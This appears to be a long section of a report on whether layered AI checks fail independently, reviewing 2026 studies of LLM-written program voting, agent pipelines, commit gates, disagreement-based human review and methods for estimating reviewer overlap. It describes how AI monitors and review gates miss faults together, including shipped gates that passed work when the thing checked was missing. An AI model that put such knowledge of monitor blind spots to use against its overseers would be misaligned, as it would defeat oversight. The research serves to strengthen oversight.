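One specification from the 1980s is a narrow basis for a general claim. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model attempted each problem five times in every combination of five languages and three prompting strategies, which were to state only the task, to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and to ask for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about thirty tests per problem.

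They introduced a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which compares the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

Redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability of the vote under independence − average reliability of its members)

Reliability here means the chance of passing every test for a problem. Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None is fully correct, so their average reliability is 0. If the failures were independent, a majority would pass any given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%, and all ten tests with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 75%. If a vote produced fully correct results in 33 of 100 such groups, while independence predicts 75, redundancy effectiveness would be 33/75 = 0.44. The other 67 groups would fail because two or more of their programs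 fail the same test.

A value of 1 means that voting achieved all of the expected gain, 0 means that it did no better than the average member, and a negative value means that it did worse.

Across all combinations, effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (The paper's other counts imply that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. It averages reliability over problems, but it doesn't explain how that leads to 0.88.)

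| What the programs have in common | Three programs: same | Three programs: mixed | Five programs: same | Five programs: mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made the largest difference, while changing the prompt had little effect. For all twelve models, adding a different model helped more than adding copies of the same one. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, effectiveness with five programs was negative, which can happen when most programs fail the same test and outvote a correct minority.

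Effectiveness measures how well a group uses its members, not how good the result is. Groups of five programs from a single model were more reliable than mixed groups of five, at 0.94 against 0.91, because strong models passed the basic tests more often and so supplied more of the single-model groups. No combination beat the best model on its own. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. This result and Codex's clean record on the anti-missile program reopen the old argument for one good version. But as with Kohli's judges, a team needs known answers to tell which model is best.

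The baseline for these figures assumes that a given program is equally likely to fail every test, so uneven difficulty could explain part of the missing gain. The researchers also compared programs in pairs, separating ordinary tests from edge cases such as the largest permitted input. In both groups, two programs failed the same test more often than chance would predict, and the excess was larger for edge cases. But difficulty also varies within each group, so the comparison cannot show how much of the overlap comes from the models.

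Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 of the partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. For another problem, many programs repeated a calculation step by step instead of using a direct formula, and ran out of time on the same large inputs.

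The study has two limits that might bias its results in opposite directions. None of its models was among the largest available, and stronger models in the sample had more distinctive failures. Its problems were small and precisely worded. Nogueira and colleagues consider this a best case for independence, since ambiguous specifications would give programs more ways to fail together. Avizienis, writing about the students' program, had argued instead that a small problem leaves little room for diversity. Neither study varied the size of the task, so the question remains open.

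### From writing programs to reviewing them

A reviewer agent judges existing work instead of writing programs, so some of these results apply to it better than others. The size of the overlap applies least well. These programs failed on a tiny share of inputs, so joint failures can exceed the rate expected under independence by a very large factor. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, they would both miss 1% under independence and can both miss at most 10%, so the factor cannot exceed ten.

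How much redundancy helps also depends on the voting rule. N-version systems usually need an answer at once, so they take the majority's. A review stack can instead stop when reviewers disagree, as the Swedish signals did. On the 419 inputs that 18 of the 48 programs got wrong, one program chosen at random is wrong 37.5% of the time, and a majority of three is wrong 31.3% of the time. If the system instead stopped whenever three programs disagreed, it would accept a wrong answer only 4.7% of the time (assuming that the 18 programs give the same wrong answer). It would also stop on 72% of those inputs, and somebody would have to find out which program was right. Letting any reviewer block a change has the same advantage and a similar drawback, so redundancy could do better under that rule than the weak results for majority voting suggest.

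Two faulty programs may give different wrong outputs, which reveals that there is an error. Reviewers lack this protection, because two reviewers who miss the same fault always give the same verdict.

The experiment suggests only that a general request for originality won't make errors independent. Asking for an unconventional program does not tell a model where it is likely to go wrong, whereas a review prompt can list repeated requests as something to check.

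In their reply, Knight and Leveson mention the closest evidence on checking. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson compared voting with other ways of dealing with faults in eight versions of a program, and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who design tests may make the same mistakes as people who write programs. An agent that believes the right circle always passes through all three points would write the faulty code, and might approve it too. But a reviewer also sees the formula, and recognising a wrong formula may be easier than thinking of the right one. Ron and colleagues have published their programs, so it would be easy to test this directly by having the same agents review the faulty ones and checking whether those that made the mistake are also the ones that miss it.

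## Agents checking agents: pipeline experiments and field records

Agents in a working pipeline are more dependent on each other than judges on a panel, which answer the same question separately, or redundant programs, which run side by side. One agent often starts from what another has written, several may read the same database, and a person may look at the result only if the agents disagree. In 2026 researchers began to test how these arrangements make agents fail together.

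### Two agents on one model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents in a pipeline fail on the same task. Their agents carried out small retail and financial tasks, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a watchlist. Each agent had a contract, a list of conditions its output had to meet. Ordinary code checked the conditions, so the blind spots of a language-model judge could not create a correlation between the agents' failures.

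In the main experiment, an agent running on Mistral Small 24B handed its work to a second agent. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B), or a model from another company (Google's Gemma 3 12B). The researchers ran each combination on 6,000 tasks and registered their hypotheses in advance.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, as a share of tasks on which either fails | Second succeeds, as a share of tasks on which the first fails |
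| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| Ministral (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemma (different company) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 12.7% |

When the same model filled both positions, at least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%. If the two agents had failed independently at the same rates, that share would have been 24%. The error correlation φ was 0.92. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a later paper about when an agent's task counts as finished, credits the 90% figure to companion work, which is this experiment.

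Changing the second model weakened the association between the two agents' failures. With two copies of Mistral Small, the odds that the second agent failed were about 780 times as high when the first had failed as when it had succeeded. This ratio fell to about 130 with Ministral and about 110 with Gemma. Chance can't explain either drop, but it could explain the difference between 130 and 110. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that using another company's model would weaken the association further, and they report that this prediction failed. In two arrangements where the agents worked separately, changing the model again weakened the association, but changing the company had no consistent effect. They disclose that they chose the odds ratio after seeing the data, but the measure they had registered also fell when Gemma replaced the second copy of Mistral Small.

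The last column of the table shows how often the second agent succeeded on tasks the first agent failed, which is the figure someone needs when adding an agent for protection. Ministral's failures were less strongly associated with the first agent's than a copy's were, but Ministral was so much weaker that it succeeded on only 2.8% of these tasks, while a copy succeeded on 8.0%. Changing the model therefore helped only when the new model was about as capable as the old one. The experiment tried one substitute from each company, too few to support a general rule about vendors.

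The second agent in this experiment continued the first one's work rather than reviewing it, so it could fail because it had received something wrong. When Grok 4.5, which failed on only 1.7% of tasks, went first, the failure rate of the Mistral agent after it dropped from 37% to 6%. But inherited errors can't fully explain the shared failures, because in one of the arrangements where agents never saw each other's output, two copies of Mistral Small still both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks on which either failed.

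Differences in task difficulty probably contributed to the overlap too, because the figures pool six kinds of task. Suppose the six kinds are equally common, every agent always fails on two of them, and each agent fails independently 9% of the time on the other four. Two unrelated agents would then both fail on 76% of the tasks on which at least one failed, close to the overlap that remained after the change of model. The rise from 79% with Gemma to 90% with a second Mistral is better evidence that shared weights increase overlap, since Gemma and the second Mistral failed about equally often.

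In a comparison that includes a newer model, pairs of related agents were also more likely than other pairs to share a mistake. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a method for sorting agents' failures by the specific mistake, such as leaving out the required closing steps after transferring a customer to a person. The comparison covered nine pairs of related agents. In three pairs, the agents ran on different versions of the same model, and in the other six, both agents ran on Sonnet 5 with different surrounding software. Four of the nine pairs shared at least one such mistake, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs. However, nine pairs is a small sample, and the six Sonnet 5 pairs are not independent evidence.

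### A guarantee that does not assume independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted a reliability figure that an operator could safely quote. The usual method multiplies the agents' individual success rates, and whether the product is too high or too low depends on what the pipeline requires.

In the experiment with two copies of one model, the agents met their contracts on 60.6% and 62.9% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would succeed on 38.1% of tasks, but the actual rate was 59.7%. At least one would succeed on 85.4%, which is the rate that matters for a redundant design, but the actual rate was 63.7%, hardly better than one agent alone. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the reliability of a pipeline that needs every agent to succeed and overestimates the reliability of one that uses agents as backups.

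An operator could drop the assumption and use only the individual success rates, but these often guarantee nothing about how often all the agents succeed together. Four agents that each succeed on 75% of tasks might each fail on a different quarter of the tasks, in which case they would never all succeed on the same one.

The certification method in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses more information:

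1. Run all the agents on the same tasks. Record how often each one succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together, and if possible do the same for each group of three.
2. Put a confidence interval around every one of these rates.
3. Consider every joint pattern of success and failure that fits the intervals, and use linear programming to find the pattern in which all the agents succeed together least often. That worst case is the certified floor.

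The floor holds with 95% confidence whatever the form of dependence, provided the tasks are independent draws from the same source. This is because the true pattern is one of the candidates unless the intervals miss it. In a test of four copies of one model on 717 tasks, all four succeeded on 53.3%. The certified floor was 24.6% when calculated from single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when groups of three were included.

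Fitting a standard model of dependence gives a more precise figure, but it may be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined the kind of hidden-score model that Turkmen and colleagues' error floor for panels is based on. In a constructed example with three agents, each agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and both agents in any pair succeed on 46.5%. The fitted model gives a 39.2% rate of all three succeeding, but the individual and pair rates are compatible with anything from 33.0% to 46.5%.

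The researchers then simulated the case where the true value was 33.0% and calculated a 95% lower limit from the fitted model. The limit was at or below the true value in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks, but in only 1% with 2,000 tasks, because more data narrowed the interval around an incorrect estimate.

A review stack needs an upper limit on how often all the reviewers miss a fault. The same kind of calculation could provide one, using misses instead of successes. The team would need a set of tasks with known faults. The result would apply only to those kinds of task, model versions and arrangement of agents, so a model upgrade would require a new measurement.

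### A fixed rule as the second check

Besides replacing one language model with another, designers can vary a stack by including a different kind of check, such as fixed rules. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared four language-model judges and one layer of fixed rules on 1,119 labelled actions. These checks screen an agent's actions before it carries them out.

Yang describes each pair of checks by the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of bad actions. For example, if two checks each miss 10% of bad actions and 5% get past both, the pair counts as 1.3 layers, because 0.1 to the power of 1.3 is about 0.05.

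Any two of the language-model judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, with a median error correlation of 0.43. The rules and one judge together counted as 1.9 to 2.1 layers, with a median error correlation of 0.01. These figures count referrals to a person as misses. If referrals count as catches, the ranges are 1.2 to 1.6 layers for two judges and 1.8 to 2.1 for the rules with one judge.

Checks with nearly independent errors can still perform poorly. On a set of actions from a third party, every layer missed most of the bad ones, and errors within the rules-judge pairs were only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

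Yang also found that in 50 of 112 batches for one judge, the provider supplied a different model version from the one requested. A team that sets up two different models may not always be running the two it chose.

### When people step in only after a disagreement

Organisations that can't have people read everything may send them only the cases on which agents disagree. This rule assumes that agents will disagree on difficult cases. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 82,332 network traffic records, which two agents sorted into four levels of severity.

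One agent was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other compared each record with the five most similar past cases. Neither was a language model. They were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of records, respectively. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records, 3.53 times the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.612.

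Suppose two reviewer agents each miss 10% of faults, and an engineer looks at a change only when their verdicts differ. A shared error defeats this safeguard because the agents agree, so the engineer never looks at the change.

| Error correlation ρ | Faults on which the reviewers disagree, so the engineer looks | Faults that both miss, so nobody looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% |

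At ρ = 0.5, the engineer is called half as often, but more than five times as many faults go undetected. A team that tracked only the number of disagreements could mistake this for an improvement.

In the network data, 57.2% of the combined system's 17,000 errors occurred when the agents agreed, largely because they agreed on 86% of records. Disagreement was still a useful warning. The published figures imply that the system was wrong on about 64% of the records where the agents disagreed and about 14% of those where they agreed.

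McDonnell and colleagues put more weight on the finding that 90.6% of the dangerous errors, those that rated a threat too low, occurred when the agents agreed. That percentage is high partly because the system takes the more severe rating when the agents disagree, which removes 93% of the dangerous errors in those cases. If the system had used a simple average of the two agents' probabilities instead, only about 41% of the dangerous errors would have occurred when the agents agreed.

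The researchers also argue that the blindness gets worse as agents improve. A larger random forest raised that agent's accuracy from 80.3% to 80.7%, and φ rose from 0.584 to 0.612. The agents disagreed less often, and dangerous errors rose from 1.83% to 2.18% of records. The changes are small, and the number of input features also differed between the two versions, so the comparison only weakly supports a general trend.

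The problem was also milder on a second dataset of hospital readmissions among diabetes patients. Joint errors were 1.30 times as common as independence would predict, φ was 0.283, and 39% of errors occurred when the agents agreed.

Changing one agent had opposite effects on the two datasets. McDonnell and colleagues removed the agent that compared past cases and used a support vector machine, another standard type of classifier, in its place. On network traffic, φ fell to 0.52 and dangerous errors became rarer, but on hospital records, φ rose to 0.70 and dangerous errors became more common. Switching to a different method can therefore increase the overlap in errors, and only a test on the pair's intended work can show whether that happens.

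As a partial remedy, they sent some unanimous verdicts to human analysts. If both agents called a record normal but their combined probabilities showed enough doubt, the system flagged it. This added 6.8% of all records to the analysts' work and reduced dangerous errors from 2.18% to 1.70%, assuming that the analysts always decide correctly. Flagging can't catch errors when both agents are confident and wrong.

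### Different models reading the same bad record

Both of McDonnell's agents worked from the same 30 measurements of each record. If those measurements made an attack look harmless, an agent using a different method might still have missed it. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much shared evidence matters compared with a shared model.

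A commit gate stands between an agent's proposal and the system it would change. In one scenario, an agent proposes a change to the structure of a database, which requires approval. The approval was withdrawn, but a stored copy still lists it as valid. Two models that read the stored copy can both reason flawlessly and still let the change through.

The researchers built 2,880 scenarios around tasks like this and froze the agents' proposals so that every gate judged the same ones. Each gate used two checks and let a proposal through only if both approved. Qwen3-4B always ran the first check, reading a source that depended on the same upstream data as the agent's own. Either Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini ran the second, reading either the same source as the first check or an independently updated copy. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe proposals that got through.

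| Second check | Same source | Independent source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by about 41 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by about 11. When the shared source was out of date and the independent one usually wasn't, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals if both read the shared source, and 7.3% if one read the independent copy. When every source was out of date, two different models reading separate sources still approved 41.4%.

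Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with simple rule-based checkers whose errors were independent by design. Two different checkers approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they read the same source and 22.8% when one read the independent copy. Shared evidence is therefore enough to make otherwise independent checkers fail together.

The results for single checks make a second vote look less valuable. Phi-4-mini alone, reading the shared source, approved 63.6% of unsafe proposals, and adding Qwen's vote lowered the rate by less than a point. Qwen alone, reading the independent source, approved 37.3%, and having it also check the shared source lowered that to 33.3%. Most of the improvement came from one check with better information. Phi-4-mini also rejected 62.8% of safe proposals when it read the independent copy, so the 22.9% in the table partly reflects its tendency to reject most proposals,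 whether safe or unsafe.

The percentages depend on how often the researchers made each source fail, and the models were small enough to run on a laptop. In a separate test on questions about financial reports, the advantage of an independent source disappeared, which suggests that a better source helps only if the reviewer can interpret it. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer, and Qwen approved slightly more unsafe answers with the correct table than with the corrupted one.

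In code review, the bad record might be a documentation page containing the statement that the payment provider ignores repeated requests, which was true until last year. Reviewers on three different base models could all read the page and conclude that the double charge can't happen. Sending the request twice to the provider's current test system would check this without relying on the page.

Evidence can also go out of date after a reviewer has read it. Zheng and colleagues connected their gates to a working database and, in 36 trials, had another program change the data between the last check and the action. Every gate that relied only on models made the same twelve unsafe changes. The reliable solution was for the database to test every condition in the same transaction as the action, so that the data could not change in between. That guard allowed no unsafe change in 216 trials, but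 it works only if the database can express every condition.

The same trials included the failure that caused the double charge, in which a reply gets lost and the client repeats its request. When each request carried an identifier, the service recognised all 96 repeats and never acted twice. With such an identifier built in, engineers no longer need every reviewer to think of repeated requests, although someone still has to check that the code uses the identifier properly.

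### Inheriting the author's reading of the specification

Sion and April point out that a second agent may pick up the coding agent's misreading of the specification from its code, tests or explanations. In their design, the verifier therefore writes tests from the specification before it sees the program, and can't change those tests afterwards. The coding agent receives examples of failures but never the tests themselves, so it can't write code merely to satisfy them.

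In the preregistered experiment on separate contexts and different models, the coding agent's final program passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, so there was no misreading for a verifier to inherit.

The fresh context also helped because the author had implemented some subtle behaviour correctly without testing it. One service used a key to recognise repeated payment requests, and the key had to belong to the user rather than to one login session. The author's tests never caught the planted faults that tied such a key, or a similar marker for page position, to the session. The verifier's tests caught them in six of ten attempts.

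A verifier that had the program from the start detected 93.7% of the planted faults, slightly more than the 90.6% detected by one that saw only the specification. Seeing the author's work did not reduce detection here, but that work was correct, and the danger that Sion and April describe arises when the author's work is wrong.

Their closest evidence of inheritance concerns questions that the specification deliberately left open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. Verifiers that used the author's model and read the specification first raised two of the five open questions in most runs. A verifier that was given the program from the start never raised those two. A program has to handle an empty key somehow, so a reader who sees the program first may not notice that the specification leaves the question open. But the verifier from another provider also read the specification first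 and never raised the two questions, so reading order can't be the only influence.

The other provider's verifier did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 of the 46 faults, equally well on 33 and better on none. It also caused fewer false alarms. After the researchers repaired their test software, the same-model verifier's tests would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, and the other provider's would have blocked none. Part of the difference in detection may therefore come from how readily each model's tests reject a program. Under the registered scoring, one planted fault got past every set of tests from both providers' models in every run. Both models may have a blind spot for that fault, or it may just be very hard to detect.

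### Records of failed runs and shipped code

Records of whole runs show that checks can also fail because agents see a warning and carry on. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from public research collections. In 72% of the runs, information that contradicted the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

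These figures don't give the success rate of agents that check each other, because the sample contains only failed runs and leaves out any run that an agent rescued by catching a mistake. The annotations also come from a language model, Claude. Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reader of the ignored evidence could have caught most of these errors, but they didn't test this.

One of their findings needed no annotation. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Checks between the agents could not have covered that answer, because it appeared after they had stopped.

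In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their own catalogue of agent workflows, in which a separate piece of code, called a gate, decides whether an agent has finished its task. They tested the gates by damaging finished work in known ways and recording which gates still accepted it. They found 47 faulty gates in code that had already passed review and shipped.

Many of the problems involved a gate that passes when the thing it should check is missing. One gate meant to catch invented legal citations built its search pattern from its list of genuine ones. An invented case from a series of law reports that the list didn't cover didn't match the pattern, so the gate never examined it. The list and the search had the same gap, much as two reviewers can rely on the same outdated document.

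After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. When the researchers damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, the gates wrongly accepted 23.3%. The gates did better on the first test because the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs. A team that tunes its reviewers on a set of seeded faults should expect them to perform worse on other kinds of faults.

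Before a later release, auditor agents that had not written the code also reviewed this software. They found three more checks that took their answer from the thing they were supposed to judge. These faults had survived earlier review, but any fault that all the agents missed would not appear in their findings.

Public records of AI code review have the same limitation, because neither Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's GitHub counts nor OpenAI's figures for its own reviewer include a complete list of the true faults. None of these records shows how many faults get past several AI reviewers into released code, how often two review products miss the same fault in the same change, or which production incidents came from changes that several agents had approved.

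The correlations in this line of research, from Yang's 0.43 to the 0.92 for two copies of Mistral Small, come from test tasks and labelled datasets, and could be higher or lower in a deployed review stack. A team could start by comparing two products' comments on the same changes, but this would not reveal faults that both products miss. The team may learn of such a fault only after it affects a customer, for example by charging them twice.

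## Estimating how independent a set of reviewers is

A team can count the faults that every reviewer misses only if it knows where the faults are, and production records rarely include that information. The team can instead plant known faults in copies of real work, have every reviewer check the copies, and record each verdict separately.

### Planting faults and scoring verdicts

In the running case, the team could take a sound version of the payment code and remove the lines that recognise a repeated request. It would also plant many other kinds of fault, each in its own change, and mix in sound changes to measure false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes such a test for AI-written research software, with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. The researchers planted some defects in two versions,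 one with a test that reveals the problem and one with a test that passes anyway. A reviewer that catches a defect only when a test exposes it is probably relying on the test instead of reading the code.

The sound changes need checking too. In that experiment, several GPT models acting as reviewers made 113 false rejections in total. They judged the tests inadequate in every one, and most of their objections were about real weaknesses.

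Every reviewer has to finish the exercise without seeing the others' comments. If the stack stops as soon as one reviewer blocks a change, there is no record of whether the others would have caught the fault, so the team needs to switch that behaviour off.

The team also has to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting, though it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A stack that acts only on verdicts lets all 28 through. Conversely, in *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a language-model judge failed to identify 211 of 553 seeded faults, but in 127 of those cases it correctly rejected the work for a different reason. If the team records both the verdict and whether the comment names the planted fault, it can score the results either way.

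### Three reviewers and 200 faults

Suppose a team plants 200 faults. Reviewers A and B run on the same base model, and C runs on another. The numbers are invented.

| Who missed the fault | Faults |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 117 |
| Only A | 10 |
| Only B | 9 |
| Only C | 29 |
| A and B, but not C | 14 |
| A and C, but not B | 4 |
| B and C, but not A | 5 |
| All three | 12 |

A and B each missed 40 faults (20%), and C missed 50 (25%). For A and B, the error correlation φ (the covariance of their misses divided by the product of the standard deviations) is:

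φ = (0.13 − 0.20 × 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.56

| Pair | Faults that both missed | Expected if independent | φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 26 | 8 | 0.56 |
| A and C | 16 | 10 | 0.17 |
| B and C | 17 | 10 | 0.20 |

The average φ is 0.31, so the effective number of votes, n_eff, is about 1.8. All three reviewers missed the same 12 faults (6%), compared with the two expected if their errors were independent.

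C has the highest miss rate, but it contributes the most to the set. Without C, 13% of the faults would escape, compared with 8% without B. A team that wants to save money should therefore drop B or A before C, provided that C's false alarms are tolerable. Reading each of the 12 faults that escaped can also show where the team needs a different kind of check, for example if nine of them involve repeated requests.

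An escape rate of 6% doesn't mean that 6% of the changes that pass review are faulty. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the conversion:

Faulty share of passed work = share of all work that is faulty × escape rate / share of all work that passes

If 10% of changes are faulty, and the stack passes 6% of faulty changes and 85% of all changes, then 0.1 × 0.06 / 0.85, or about 0.7%, of the passed changes are faulty.

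### Bounds that need no assumption

Sometimes a team knows how each reviewer performs alone but not how often they fail together. The separate miss rates p₁ and p₂ still limit the share of faults that both miss:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit holds because the faults that both reviewers miss can't outnumber those the better reviewer misses. The lower limit matters only for poor reviewers. If each misses 60% of the faults, they must have at least 20% in common, because the two shares add up to 120%.

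For A and B, the limits are 0%, where the pair catches everything, and 20%, where the second reviewer adds nothing. Testing each reviewer separately can't rule out either case.

The number of faults that each pair of reviewers both missed limits how many all three could have missed. A and C missed 16 of the same faults, so all three can't have missed more than 16. B missed 40 faults, of which it shared 26 with A and 17 with C. Those add up to 43, which is three more than B missed, so all three must have missed at least three. The pairwise figures alone therefore allow an escape rate anywhere from 1.5% to 8%. Bhardwaj and colleagues' certified floor for agent pipelines uses the same reasoning, with allowance for sampling error. A team that keeps every reviewer's verdict on every seeded fault doesn't need these bounds for those faults, because it can count the 12 that all three missed.

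### How many faults a test needs

If a stack lets 1% of faults through, the chance that it catches all of n independently drawn faults is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 299. If a team seeds about 300 faults and none escape, the result therefore supports an escape rate below 1% at 95% confidence. To support the same claim, the team would need 473 faults if one escapes and 628 if two escape. To support a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 faults with no escapes.

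The 12 escapes among 200 faults give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10% for the escape rate. Each φ in the example is uncertain by about 0.15 either way. These φ estimates are precise enough to show that A and B are more alike than either is to C, but not whether A or B is closer to C.

Repeated runs on the same defects are not a substitute for testing new ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared four arrangements for AI code review on eight planted defects, with three runs each. One arrangement caught 22 of 24 and another caught 14. The p-value for that difference was 0.017 if all the runs were treated as independent, but 0.0625 with the defect as the unit of analysis, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The runs were far from independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of defect and arrangement, the reviewer caught the defect in all three runs or in none.

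The formula for n_eff applies to the test as well as to the panel. If a team runs 100 faults three times each, and results on the same fault correlate at 0.8, the 300 results carry about as much information as results from 115 separate faults. Results on 300 variants of the double charge would also be correlated, since a reviewer that never checks for repeated requests would miss nearly all of them.

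Running the same reviewer repeatedly shows how much its results vary. Two of Kwon's arrangements started with identical prompts, but in the first round one caught 15 of the 24 and the other caught 20. A team that compares two reviewers on one run each could mistake a gap like this for a difference between the reviewers.

### Why planted faults can mislead

A test gives statistical confidence only about faults like the ones it contains. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed seeding software with faults. A standard objection is that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) attribute this objection to the reliability researcher John Musa and his co-authors.

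The easiest faults to plant are small automatic edits, such as changing a "less than" to a "greater than", which produce programs called mutants. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) reports the criticism that single edits don't represent most real faults, which often need changes in several places. It also cites a finding that 73% of real faults are coupled to mutants, meaning that tests that detect the mutants tend to detect the real fault too. This finding gives some support for using mutants, but about a quarter of real faults were not coupled to them, and the finding concerns tests rather than reviewers who read code.

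The choice of faults can decide the result. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code by an author from its own model family and caught all five ordinary bugs on every run. A second set of bugs broke conventions that the code didn't state, such as how an insurer divides a yearly premium into days. Claude's detection rate on those ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the arithmetic revealed about the convention. A test with only the ordinary bugs would have made the reviewer look perfect. It also couldn't have produced a value for φ, which is undefined when a reviewer catches every bug.

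Even φ depends on the mix of faults selected as well as on the reviewers. In the earlier example of reviewers that miss 90% of hard faults and 5% of the rest, φ is 0.67 when 20% of the faults are hard. If the team plants only 5% hard faults, φ drops to 0.41 and the share of faults that two reviewers both miss drops from 16.4% to 4.3%, although the reviewers haven't changed.

It helps to plant faults that really occurred, which a team can do by undoing the fix for an old bug. *IBIR* (2020) describes a tool that injects faults modelled on bug reports. But a model may have seen a public bug and its fix in training, and a collection of known bugs omits those nobody found. The team should also hold back some faults while it adjusts its prompts, since the gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired did much worse on new kinds of damage.

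### Capture–recapture

Another method estimates the number of remaining natural faults without planting artificial ones. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then catch a second sample and count how many are already marked. If most are, the population can't be much larger than the number they marked.

For reviewers, a fault that both find counts as a recaptured animal. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician George Pólya with applying the idea to two proofreaders in 1975, although Briand and colleagues cite a 1973 report that did the same with two software testers. If one reviewer finds a faults, the other finds b, and c faults appear on both lists:

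Estimated total = a × b / c

Suppose one reviewer finds 60 faults, another finds 50, and 40 of these are found by both. The second reviewer found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the faults, then its 50 are two-thirds of a total of 75. Together the reviewers found 70 different faults, so an estimated five remain undiscovered.

The weak step is the assumption that the second reviewer does as well on the faults the first one missed as on those the first one found. Suppose the code contains 20 more faults that neither reviewer can see. Then 25 remain undiscovered, but a, b and c are unchanged, so the estimate is still five. The team cannot tell from the two lists that this estimate is too low.

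The independence assumption is equivalent to setting the following ratio to 1, as *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) explains:

(found by both × found by neither) / (found only by one × found only by the other)

In the example, this ratio is 40 × 5 / (20 × 10) = 1. With 25 undiscovered faults instead of 5, it would be 5. In the seeded test, the ratio was about 2.5 for reviewers A and C and about 19 for A and B. If the reviewers who produced the two lists were as dependent as A and C, about 12 faults would remain; if they were as dependent as A and B, about 97 would. These figures show how much the estimate changes with the reviewers' dependence, although using the seeded ratio again raises the question of whether planted faults resemble natural ones.

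*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes the general point that models that fit the observed data equally well can produce arbitrarily different totals. It advises giving no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption about the unobserved part of the population.

Tests with human inspectors support this. Briand and colleagues estimated the number of defects in requirements documents from inspections by software professionals at NASA, and compared the estimates with the defects that the researchers already knew about or that later work had revealed. The estimates were usually too low, and no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best models allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their median error was between 5% and 16%. They recommended a jackknife estimator, which extrapolates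 from the defects that only a few inspectors found. For the NASA documents, the known total included only defects found during development, so the real shortfall could have been larger.

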